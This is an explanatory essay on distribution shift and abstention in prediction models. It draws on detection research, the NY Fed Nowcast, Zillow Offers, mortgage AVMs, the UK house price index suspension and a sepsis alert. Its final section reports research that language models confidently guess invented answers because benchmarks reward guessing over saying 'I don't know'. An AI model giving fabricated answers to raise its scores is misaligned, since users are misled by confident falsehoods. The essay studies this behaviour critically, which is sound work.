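Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that working out a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing the right answers requires an assumption about the shift. Even with unlimited old data and a perfect record of the new inputs, one can calculate the accuracy of an arbitrary model only if these and the assumption together leave only one possible $P(Y \mid X)$ for the new cases.

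Two kinds of distribution shift can produce identical inputs, as a housing example shows. Suppose a model predicts that every large home will sell for at least £270,000 and that no small one will. In the old data, 90 of 100 large homes and 30 of 100 small ones sold for that much, so the model was right 80% of the time. This month 400 homes come to market, 250 of them large.

One explanation is that more owners of large homes decided to sell, while the chance that a home of a given size reaches £270,000 stayed the same. The model is then right about 225 of the large homes and 105 of the small ones, or 82.5% overall. The other explanation is that homes worth at least £270,000 now make up 80% of the market instead of 60%, while the share of large homes within each price group stayed the same. That also produces exactly 250 large homes, but the model is right about only 310 of the 400 homes,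 or 77.5%. The descriptions can't show which explanation is true. If prices can change freely, the accuracy could be anything from zero to 100%.

Estimates of accuracy can still be useful despite the theorem. Garg and colleagues propose a practical method that sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model was right on 90% of old cases and 72% of new ones exceed the threshold, its estimated accuracy on the new cases is 72%. In their tests on images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. After the £40,000 fall, the share of terraces above the threshold would not change, so neither would the estimated accuracy.

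### Why records hide more than photographs

Much of the research on detection uses photographs, where covariate shift is the natural concern. Blurring a picture of a dog, for example, changes the image but not its correct label. For tabular data, by contrast, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* that changes in $P(Y \mid X)$ were the most prevalent natural shifts across five datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Five datasets are too few to show how common such shifts are in general, but there is a good reason to expect them. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that tables often leave out variables that affect the outcome. The record of a house, for instance, includes its floor area but not whether local banks are lending, so if they stop, the price changes while the record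 stays the same.

Concept shift also seems to reduce accuracy more than covariate shift does. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) used nine tabular datasets to test XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. Both models were less accurate under concept shift, though the datasets differed in other ways too.

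A model that looks up the most similar past cases can retrieve ones whose answers are out of date. *TabDivER* (2026) found that this happened often on datasets where the test cases came later than the training cases. The paper proposed retrieving a more varied set of records, which improved one model slightly and made another slightly worse, so variety is no substitute for recent evidence. Property valuers face the same problem, because the comparable sale that most closely matches a house may have taken place just before the market stopped.

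### Engineering estimates beyond the data

The engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues are the closest of these experiments to house valuation, because the models estimate a number and report a range around it. The researchers arranged the tests in what they call a shift ladder. On the first rung, the new cases come from the same conditions as the training data. On the second, they lean towards one end of some physical variable, such as air temperature, but still overlap with the training data. On the third, they come from conditions that are rare or absent in the training data. For example, a model of a power plant learns from the coolest 75% of hours and then predicts output in the hottest 25%.

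Nobody tuned the methods on data from the new conditions, just as a valuation model can't be tuned on future sales. Interval coverage dropped sharply on the third rung for several reasons, each corresponding to a weakness in one of the detectors.

Models built from decision trees, long a standard choice for tabular data, gave no warning that their training data no longer applied. A decision tree divides its inputs at thresholds, and its output is constant beyond the last one. In one test, models were trained on the heating needs of buildings with up to 25% glazing and then estimated them for buildings with 40%. Two tree-based methods gave an average of 22.8 kWh per square metre at both 25% and 40%, but the true average at 40% was 25.4. The ranges did not change either, and those of the five tree-based methods contained the true value only 2% to 4% of the time. A valuation model of this kind,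 trained only on flats of up to 120 square metres, would treat a flat of 200 square metres as if it had 120, with an equally narrow range.

Distance-based methods did widen their ranges, but the researchers could not tell from the old data how much widening was needed. A Gaussian process's predictions become less certain farther from its training cases, at a rate that depends on a formula the user selects. The researchers chose the formula that worked best on held-out old cases. For one version of the method, this cut interval coverage on the ship turbine data from 100% to 54% and raised it on the heating data from 25% to 72%. More generally, improvement on old cases was almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvement on the third rung. A developer who tests a valuation model thoroughly on last year's sales therefore learns little about its ranges under new conditions.

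Disagreement among the five neural networks in the ensemble was more informative. The ensemble gave wider ranges where its errors were larger, with a typical correlation of 0.65. But the ranges were much too narrow and contained the true value only 60% of the time. An ensemble might therefore help people decide which cases to check first, even when its ranges are too narrow.

The weighted conformal method, which compares new inputs with old ones, came closest to detecting when its training data no longer applied. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it gave no estimate in 98% of cases. The estimates it did give were not always reliable. On a dataset on concrete strength, it gave ranges for 3% of cases, and only 67% of those ranges contained the true value, though there were only about eight such cases in each run.

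In two datasets, the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, and one of these resembles the stopped housing market. A model converted electrical readings from a cheap air-quality sensor on an Italian road into carbon monoxide levels. It was trained on hours before 1 December 2004 and then ran through the winter. Cold weather and sensor ageing changed the carbon monoxide level that a given reading indicated, much as a shock changes what a given house is worth. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter hours were outside the earlier range. Yet in each month from December to March, one method's 95% intervals contained the true level only 69% to 74% of the time. On held-out hours from before December, coverage had been at least 93% for that method and the three others tracked, so tests in November would not have revealed the problem.

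The comparison of inputs did detect a change here, and the method withheld 68% of its winter estimates. Presumably it could recognise winter from the combination of temperature, humidity and sensor readings. It was responding to the season and not to the changed meaning of the readings, so it might have missed a similar change in midsummer. Real shocks often leave traces in the inputs, which is a reason for some optimism, but the method can catch them only if those traces appear when the estimates become less accurate.

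The results come from only seven datasets, three of them from simulators, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other problems. The failure of the tree-based models is more likely to carry over, because it follows from how decision trees work.

### When low confidence stops being a warning

A system that withholds its least confident answers doesn't need to detect a shift if its confidence still falls in the right places. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far such systems fall short of the ideal. If a classifier would be right on a share $a$ of all cases and answers a share $c$ of them, a perfect rule would withhold wrong answers first. With $\text{acc}(c)$ for the classifier's actual accuracy on the cases it answers, the shortfall is

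$$\Delta(c) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{acc}(c).$$

A classifier that is right on 80% of all cases could in principle answer 70% of them without an error. If it is right on only 90% of the cases it answers, it falls ten percentage points short of that ideal. A plain error rate mixes low accuracy with poor choice of which cases to answer. The shortfall separates them, because a less accurate classifier is also compared with a lower ideal.

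On the corrupted photographs and cancer images described earlier, the shortfall grew as the shift got stronger. Rabanser and Papernot found the same when they sheared, rotated and moved artificial data points arranged in two interlocking crescents.

Better calibration would not have solved this. Suppose an engineer finds that a classifier is overconfident and lowers all its scores, so that 95% becomes 85% and 90% becomes 78%. The cases stay in the same order, so a system that withholds the lowest-scoring 30% still withholds the same ones. In tests without any shift, the usual recalibration method brought the stated probabilities closer to the actual accuracy but hardly reduced the shortfall. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it more, because averaging changed the order of the cases.

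*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on satellite images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. Under cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on the rest when images were clean, but this gain shrank to zero as the corruption grew worse. For a few models it turned slightly negative, which means that withholding answers at random would have worked better.

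Part of that decline would have occurred even with a perfect rule for withholding answers. On clean images, such a rule could have raised accuracy from 84% to 93% by withholding 10% of answers. At 15% accuracy, it could have reached only 16.7%, because there were far more errors than it was allowed to withhold. The researchers also measured the average excess error compared with a perfect ordering, which allows for this effect. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud, so the ranking of answers by confidence had also become worse.

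Confident errors matter most when deciding whether to withhold an estimate. Across the corrupted images, about one answer in ten was wrong, had a stated confidence above 90%, and came from an image that the corruption had moved unusually far in the model's internal representation. Recalibrating on clean images made no difference under cloud. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, so users would get worse probabilities in everyday use.

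All the shifts in these two studies changed the inputs but not the correct answers, and real cloud may differ from simulated cloud. Even so, the results are evidence against relying on a model's confidence in a housing shock, because confidence was a poor guide in these studies even though the inputs had visibly changed.

### Is "unfamiliar" the right thing to look for?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the basic idea behind these detectors is flawed, so improving them won't fix the problem. Training a model only to tell cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If some feature of the dog resembles a truck's, the model can misclassify the dog with high confidence. Low confidence means that the model can't separate the classes it was trained on, and a large distance from the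 training data means that the case has unusual features. Neither necessarily means that the case came from a different source than the training data.

Experiments on images support this. A network that had learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. The distance method rated a dog picture as more suspicious than a familiar one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across 14 larger networks, a confidence threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images also passed, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

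The usual remedies also have flaws. With more training data, the models in an ensemble agree more closely, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign of unfamiliarity. A density score measures how common an input was in the old data, but not where new inputs are likely to come from. Suppose old homes averaged 90 square metres with a standard deviation of 15, and homes in a new development average 120. Homes of 60 and 120 square metres were equally rare in the old data, so they get the same score, even though the larger one is far more likely to come from the development. Training a network on examples of unfamiliar images helped when later ones were similar, but in one test it lowered accuracy on familiar objects in altered images by more than ten percentage points.

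*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply to the critique, though it qualifies the evidence more than the argument. It found that one popular test had been counting a category from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a detector's score from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911, where 1 is perfect. Some reported failures may therefore come from faulty tests. But the paper describes this finding as complementary to the critique, and it finds a similar gap between ordinary detectors and ones that have seen the unfamiliar data.

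*MOOD* (2026) tested 15 methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs to models that predict numerical properties of materials. In some cases, these detectors did little better than guessing, even though a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds could separate unfamiliar materials from familiar ones using the model's internal features. A better detector could help in those cases. In others, even the classifier failed because the features contained no sign of the difference, so a better detector could not help.

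Li and colleagues' critique only partly applies to deciding whether to withhold an estimate. They count it as an error when a detector flags a familiar but ambiguous image. But a lender would want a warning about a familiar but ambiguous house, because the lender needs to know whether the estimate is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors by that standard on 14 datasets whose inputs had shifted. A shift counted as harmful if it reduced accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and seven of the 14 did. Each detector examined batches of 128 cases, with a threshold meant to give false alarms 5% of the time when nothing had changed.

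A standard batch test raised an alarm on at least 91% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts. It also raised one on every batch for five of the seven harmless shifts. In one of those five, which involved predicting incomes, the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points. A lender who stopped valuing homes at every such alarm would give up many good estimates. Top probability also gave many false alarms, but it did better than the critique might suggest. It caught at least 96% of batches for six harmful shifts, perhaps because averaging over 128 cases reveals a general fall in confidence that is hard to see in single cases.

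Nguyen and colleagues' detector briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its answers on the new batch while staying correct on a set of old cases with known answers. If it can easily do both, the new batch is probably unlike the old cases. The detector gave the best balance of the methods they compared, but with both models they tried, it still raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches for two harmless shifts. They also prove that no monitor of this kind can match harm perfectly, because harm depends only on whether the new cases fall where the model makes mistakes. They say the method does not cover concept shift.

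### Evidence from outside the model

A system can notice that the terraced house has lost £40,000 only if it has information that depends on prices. When the market has stopped, some of the available signals are more informative about prices than others.

The number of house sales is easy to collect. A drop from 40 a month to none shows that a house-price model's evidence is getting older, but not whether prices have moved. News reports can identify the cause and date of a shock, sometimes before it affects any sales. If three lenders withdraw their mortgage offers on a Monday, there is reason to doubt Tuesday's estimates. But most alarming news never moves house prices much, so anyone who uses news as a trigger for withholding estimates should check how often it would have given a false alarm in the past.

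Failed sales are more informative than unsold listings because they involve actual offers. If a buyer withdraws from a purchase at £300,000 and the best new offer is £265,000, the owner knows roughly what the house would sell for. Three months on the market at £300,000 without an offer suggests that a house is worth less than that, but not how much less. Automated valuation models learn from completed sales, so they normally miss both kinds of evidence.

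Developers could also add such signals to the model's inputs, including the mortgage rate and the previous month's number of sales. Part of the concept shift would then become covariate shift. If the training data only included mortgage rates up to 6%, a rate of 9% would set off a distance-based detector. The training data would still not show what houses sell for at 9%, so the lender would have a reason to doubt the estimate but no better estimate to use.

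The best evidence that a model's training data no longer apply comes from the first few new sales. Lawal and colleagues found that methods whose errors grew most also lost the most interval coverage, and they recommend watching for a rise in errors as soon as some outcomes arrive. Detecting a large fall in prices takes far fewer sales than certifying that a model is accurate. If a model's usual error is £24,000, its average error over $n$ sales normally varies by about £24,000 divided by $\sqrt{n}$, or £12,000 for four sales. With four sales, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a general price fall of £40,000 more than nine times in ten. Detecting a fall of £10,000 eight times in ten would take about 45 sales.

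This calculation assumes that the first sales are ordinary. If all four owners had to sell in a hurry and accepted £40,000 less than a patient seller would have, the test would raise the same alarm even though general prices had not changed. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to find out why each owner sold.

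## What did deployed models do when conditions changed?

People who run a model during a shock have to decide whether to trust it before they know the right answers, whereas researchers testing a detector already have those answers and can check whether its alarms were justified. During the pandemic, economists, a company that bought homes, mortgage lenders, government statisticians and hospital staff all faced this decision. Some stopped using their model within weeks, some took a year and a half to stop, and some used it more than before.

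### The New York Fed's weekly GDP estimate

The first official figure for US GDP growth comes out about a month after each quarter ends. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing an earlier, weekly estimate called the Staff Nowcast, and it kept publishing through the worst of the pandemic. In mid-2021 its estimate for the second quarter was 3.7%, according to MNI's *NY Fed GDP Nowcast* (2021), while the first official figure was 6.5%.

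The bank suspended the Nowcast that September, about 18 months after the pandemic began. In a notice quoted by the Reuters columnist McGeever, the bank blamed uncertainty around the pandemic and volatile data. Other major institutions had not stopped their own forecasts, so people who relied on the Nowcast had alternatives.

Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe the repaired model, which the bank launched on 8 September 2023. Like the old one, it assumes that a few hidden factors move many economic series together. If employment, retail sales and factory orders all fall, the model infers that a shared factor has fallen and lowers its estimate of GDP growth. The main repair concerns how large a monthly shock to a factor can be:

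$$\text{shock}_t = \sigma_t \times s_t \times \varepsilon_t, \qquad \ln \sigma_t^2 = \ln \sigma_{t-1}^2 + \gamma\,\upsilon_t.$$

$\varepsilon_t$ and $\upsilon_t$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The usual size of a shock, $\sigma_t$, can drift from month to month at a pace that depends on $\gamma$. The multiplier $s_t$ is normally 1 but takes a value between 2 and 5 in a month with a one-off extreme. Each series has its own $\sigma_t$ and $s_t$.

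Suppose shocks to a factor are usually about 0.5 points, and one month brings a shock of 5. If volatility is fixed, a shock ten times the usual size is practically impossible under a bell curve, and fitting the model to that month can badly distort it. If $\sigma_t$ has doubled to 1 and $s_t$ is 5, the same shock is ordinary. The model can then go back to treating smaller surprises normally.

The economists also added a "COVID factor", which operates only from March to September 2020. It helps the model account for the pandemic data, but it won't help in the next crisis, when somebody would have to recognise the new kind of shock and add another factor for it.

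To test the new model, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what it would have estimated each week in 2020 from the data then available. For the second quarter, the estimates would have been:

| Date in 2020 | Growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Before 3 April | +1.4% |
| 3 April | −2.2% |
| Mid-April | −16.4% |
| Early May, after the April employment figures | −143.1% |
| Next update | −105.4% |
| Final estimate | −36.6% |
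| First official figure, 30 July | −32.9% |

The final estimate was respectable for such a quarter, but the two estimates in May were impossible. An annual rate shows how much the economy would change if the quarter's change continued for a year, and even an economy that stopped producing anything could shrink by only 100%. A one-line check against that limit would have justified withholding both estimates.

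The new model also reports ranges that should contain the official figure 50% and 68% of the time. The 68% range was 2.9 points wide at the start of the second quarter, grew to 6.5 points in April and ended at 2.8. The final estimate was 3.7 points out, but its range extended only about 1.4 points on either side. The final estimate for the third quarter was 8.2 points out, with a range of about the same width. Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog, notes that the second-quarter ranges stayed "relatively tight" despite the large swings. Their narrowness was a fault, because a user would have taken it as a sign that the estimate was reliable.

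In the New York Fed (2023) press release, Almuzara said the new features significantly improve the model's forecasts. The published comparison with the old model covers only 2006 to 2019, when the typical error of the final estimate was 1.1 percentage points for the new model and 1.2 for the old. From late 2020 to early 2023, the new model's typical error was 2.8 points. For the first two quarters of 2022, it would have estimated growth of 4.1% and 1.9%, but the first official figures showed the economy shrinking.

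The reconstruction also favors the model, since the economists designed it after seeing what happened in 2020. They acknowledge that some of its techniques did not exist then. The repairs may well have made the model more stable than the old one would have been, but its ranges were still far too narrow during the shock it was rebuilt to handle.

### Zillow kept buying

Zillow, the American property website, publishes automated estimates of current home values called Zestimates. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow's leaders explained that this required them to forecast prices accurately three to six months ahead.

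Zillow stopped buying homes early in the pandemic, but Zillow Group's 2021 annual report, *Form 10-K*, attributes the pause to public health orders and people's safety. By early August 2020, Zillow was buying again in every market where it had paused. House prices then rose at what the company called an unprecedented rate, and Zillow bought homes faster.

On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) disclosed how far its forecasts had missed. It had aimed to keep its return on each home within two percentage points of breaking even, but the return was 5.76% in the second quarter, and the company expected a loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 home, that is a change from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000 to $28,000. As in Cook County, the direction of the error depended on what the market did next. A buyer whose forecasts are too low makes an unexpected profit,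 which is less likely to prompt an investigation than a loss.

Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes on 18 October, citing a shortage of renovation capacity, and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Zillow bought 9,680 homes that quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). If the whole write-down was for homes bought that quarter, it averaged about $31,000 per home.

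The problem grew so quickly partly because Zillow was buying three homes for every one it sold. It could be sure of a home's resale price only when it sold the home, so most of its money was in homes whose resale prices it did not yet know.

The homes Zillow bought were also not a random sample of those it valued. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose a company makes offers on ten homes that are each worth $400,000, and offers $380,000 for five and $420,000 for the other five. Its average offer is right, but if only the owners with high offers accept, it overpays by $20,000 on every home it buys. Some of a property fund's valuation errors cancel out, but a buyer can't rely on that if sellers mostly accept the offers that are too high.

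### How much of the loss was model error?

Zillow's Homes segment, which was mostly Zillow Offers, lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021. Write-downs on homes made up $407.9 million, less than half of the loss. The rest included $71.2 million of impairment and restructuring costs and $63.8 million of interest. The segment had also lost $320.3 million in 2020, before the forecasts went badly wrong.

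In its annual report, Zillow blamed the closure on unpredictable prices, limited capacity and other operational problems. These reasons overlap, because if a shortage of builders delays a home's renovation by three months, the model has to forecast its price three months further ahead.

Investors suing Zillow blame its managers more than its model. A court order attached to Zillow's petition to the US Supreme Court summarises their allegations (Zillow Group, 2026). Managers allegedly raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% under Project Ketchup, a programme meant to help Zillow catch up with competitors. The number of homes Zillow bought more than doubled in a single quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut what it paid contractors, who then turned down work, causing the renovation backlog.

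An extra 7% on a $400,000 home is $28,000, as much as the largest loss per home that Zillow expected. If the allegations are right, an accurate model could have led to similar losses. Zillow's annual report describes the overpayments as unintentional, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate increase in offers. Zillow's lawyers argued on appeal that the company first revealed the manual increases in November 2021, so it does not seem to dispute making some. The courts have not decided who is right, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

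A person who can overrule a model makes it safer only if that person has better information and no strong incentive to ignore it. According to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, investors allege that Zillow's algorithms at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so the company missed its buying targets. Raising the offers would then have corrected for the model's last error shortly before the error changed direction. The managers also had a target for the number of homes to buy, which gave them a reason to prefer high offers.

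Zillow closed the business that depended on its forecasts but kept publishing Zestimates. In its annual report, Zillow puts their median error at 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes. A curious homeowner can tolerate a 7% error, but it is too large for a company that needs to stay within two points of breaking even.

### Models that return no value

The automated valuation models (AVMs) that mortgage lenders use already withhold some estimates. The industry calls coverage the "hit rate", the share of requested properties for which an AVM returns a value. Lenders need to know the hit rate as well as the average error because, as Andrew Gadsden's *European AVM Alliance* points out, an AVM can look accurate by declining the hard cases. A fair comparison of two AVMs would use only the homes that both value.

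AVMs also attach a confidence score to each value. The European AVM Alliance, which represents AVM suppliers, specifies in its *Key Requirements to be fulfilled for AVMs receiving the “EAA AVM Label”* that a lender must be able to convert the score directly into a forecast standard deviation. If this is 8% and errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of sale prices should be within 8% of the estimate, or between £276,000 and £324,000 for the £300,000 terraced house. The alliance's members must also report confidence on a common scale from 0 to 7. A lender might accept an AVM's value only if its score is above a certain level, and send a surveyor to the other homes.

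This system works well for a converted chapel, because it would probably give the chapel a low confidence score or no value at all. But the forecast standard deviation measures only the spread of errors, which the European AVM Alliance's *Glossary of Terms & Definitions* treats separately from bias. As with the detectors described earlier, a general fall in prices would not change the confidence scores or the hit rate until new sales came in.

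Recent work has mostly tried to make the scores easier to compare and use. In August 2025 MISMO, the standards body of the US mortgage industry, published its *Automated Valuation Model Common Confidence Score Standard and Guidance*, which standardises how suppliers calculate the scores. A common score should help a lender choose between suppliers, but it does not solve the problem of out-of-date sales. *Assessing the accuracy of individual property values estimated by automated valuation models* (2023) examines how a valuer could judge a single AVM estimate. It notes that European valuation standards let valuers use an AVM only if they are satisfied that its inputs and outputs are relevant, which leaves the valuer to notice when the market has changed.

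### Lenders used AVMs more in 2020

When the UK locked down in March 2020, surveyors could no longer visit homes. Lenders delayed or cancelled many valuations that a computer could not do, according to John Charcol's *COVID-19 Update*, a mortgage broker's note from the time. But many mainstream lenders updated their automated valuation models during the two months when valuers could not enter homes, and some could then use them for many more loans, according to MPA's *Back to basics*. Buy-to-let and other specialist lenders generally did not.

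Lenders therefore relied more on automated estimates just as the sales behind those estimates were going out of date. They had some reason to do this, because the usual alternative, a surveyor's visit, was unavailable, and withholding the AVM's estimate would often have meant refusing or postponing the loan. Surveyors working from home also had few new sales to go on.

Lenders could also limit the harm from a wrong estimate without changing the estimate. MoneyAge's *Paradigm adds lender AVM levels to Covid-19 support page* describes a list for mortgage brokers of the maximum percentage of an AVM's value that each lender would lend. With a limit of 60%, for example, a lender would lend at most £180,000 on the terraced house, and the price could fall by 40% before the house was worth less than the loan, but a borrower who needed 90% would have to wait. By 27 April, lenders were using more remote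 valuations and had begun to raise their loan limits again, according to Knight Frank's *Residential Market Outlook* (2020).

Some people in the industry did worry about the models. Financial Reporter's *Will physical valuations ever be replaced by desktop alternatives?* warned that AVMs might become unreliable if prices dropped sharply and then rebounded. None of these accounts describes a supplier or lender switching off an AVM because of that risk. They also don't compare the AVMs' estimates with later sale prices, so we can't tell from them whether the lenders' confidence was justified.

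### The house price index stopped

The government's statisticians made the opposite decision. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the land registries of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland produce the UK House Price Index, which tracks average prices using completed sales. In May 2020 they suspended it, starting with the April figures due on 17 June. ONS's *UK House Price Index* (2020) explains that far fewer people were buying homes and that registry staff were processing sales more slowly because they had to work from home.

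Somebody asked the ONS why it had stopped publishing figures that were "crucial to house buying decisions". ONS (2020) replied that when the April index was due, it had received less than 1% of the sales it would normally expect. For May it had about 5%. An average based on so few sales could change sharply depending on which homes happened to sell, even if prices had not moved.

The suspension was short, and the ONS supplied the missing figures later. Registers of Scotland's *UK House Price Index resumes publication on Wednesday 19 August* (2020) gives a timetable that began with the April index, nine weeks late, and returned to normal on 21 October. An index for April is still useful in August, but a mortgage lender can't catch up later in the same way, because a buyer who needed a loan in April may have lost the house by then.

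Waiting solved the shortage of sales but did not reveal how the lockdown had affected prices. The delayed April index showed prices in England 2.5% higher than a year earlier. ONS (2020) pointed out that a purchase typically takes six to eight weeks to complete, so the figures reflected prices agreed before the restrictions. A lender could not, therefore, take the new index as evidence that the market had survived the lockdown.

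Other organisations kept publishing indexes. Dataloft's *data in a time of covid* (2020) lists those from Nationwide and Halifax, two large mortgage lenders, and from Hometrack, an AVM supplier, and warns that the few sales that went ahead might not be representative. People could still get a figure, but they had to judge for themselves whether the ONS had been too cautious or the others not cautious enough.

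### The nurses and the sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, a kind of change called concept shift. A fever that had been a useful sign of bacterial infection could now be a symptom of COVID-19.

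The model did not detect the change. Nurses reported that it was producing too many alerts, and the committee that oversees the hospital's clinical AI decided to stop using it. That decision came between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a letter by Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021). One of the letter's authors chairs the committee.

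Wong and colleagues checked the nurses' impression against records from 24 hospitals, including Michigan's:

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 patient | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

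The nurses were right that alerts had increased, but that does not prove the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients who did from 9% to only 14%. The rest of the increase could have come from correct warnings about very ill people, false alarms about COVID-19 fevers, or both. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether it fell.

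The hospital still had good reason to act. Its staff were under great pressure, and as Wong and colleagues point out, hospitals design their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have led to the wrong treatment for a patient with COVID-19. The hospital may also have lost little by switching the model off, though it would have lost more with a better model. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a University of Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, according to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*.

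The nurses noticed the problem quickly because each extra alert interrupted their work. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss more cases, they would have had fewer interruptions and less reason to complain. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals make it easy for staff to report concerns. They also recommend that a committee regularly compare the model's predictions with patients' outcomes, which could reveal missed cases.

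## Do language models decline to estimate when they lack grounds?

The sepsis model, the GDP model and the valuation models each turn a fixed set of inputs into one kind of number. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accepts almost any text and replies with text, so people can ask it to estimate nearly anything. Unlike an AVM, which returns no value for some homes, a language model has no built-in rule for withholding an estimate. It can produce a figure for the converted chapel as fluently as for the terraced house.

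A language model's training data also end at a particular date. If they end in January and the market stops in March, a model asked in May will start from pre-shock prices, just as the AVM does. But the user can tell it that no house has sold for two months, or that a buyer pulled out at £300,000 and the best new offer is £265,000. An ordinary AVM has no input for either fact. A language model can also explain in words why its estimate is uncertain, as the Red Book requires valuers to do. Whether it does so depends partly on what its developers rewarded in training.

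### A test on which guessing always pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such guesses to both main stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts follow patterns that it can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage. House prices partly follow patterns, so a model can use floor area and location to come close to a price it has never seen, but it can't work out from them exactly what one particular buyer paid.

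In the second stage, developers adjust the model to give better answers and judge progress largely by test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Of ten widely used tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing invented facts.

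They propose that tests subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when its chance $p$ of being right is above some threshold $t$, the penalty for a wrong answer should be $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering then has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > t.$$

This is Chow's rule as a marking scheme. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

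Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. Its expected scores would be:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers all 100 | Answers only the 60 | Answers none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 54 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | −36 | 36 | 0 |
| 9 | −240 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the best policy is to guess on everything. Even a one-point penalty makes it better to leave the 40 hard questions blank. With a nine-point penalty, answering the 60 easier questions scores no better on average than leaving them blank, because a 90% chance of being right only breaks even.

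Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the tests that already dominate rankings, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence alongside nine that reward guessing. Stating the threshold also lets evaluators check whether a model follows it, by asking the same questions with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A model that used the instruction properly would answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, and a smaller share of its answers would be wrong.

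The argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its test score, but not how much real models guess because of scoring rather than, say, because they are bad at predicting which questions they can answer correctly. Experiments on models at different stages of training help to answer that question.

### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have answers and some do not. For example, nobody can say how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers sorted the datasets into six groups:

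- questions to which nobody knows the answer
- questions based on a false premise
- questions whose answers may have changed since the model's training
- questions of opinion
- questions that leave out a necessary fact
- questions whose intended meaning is unclear

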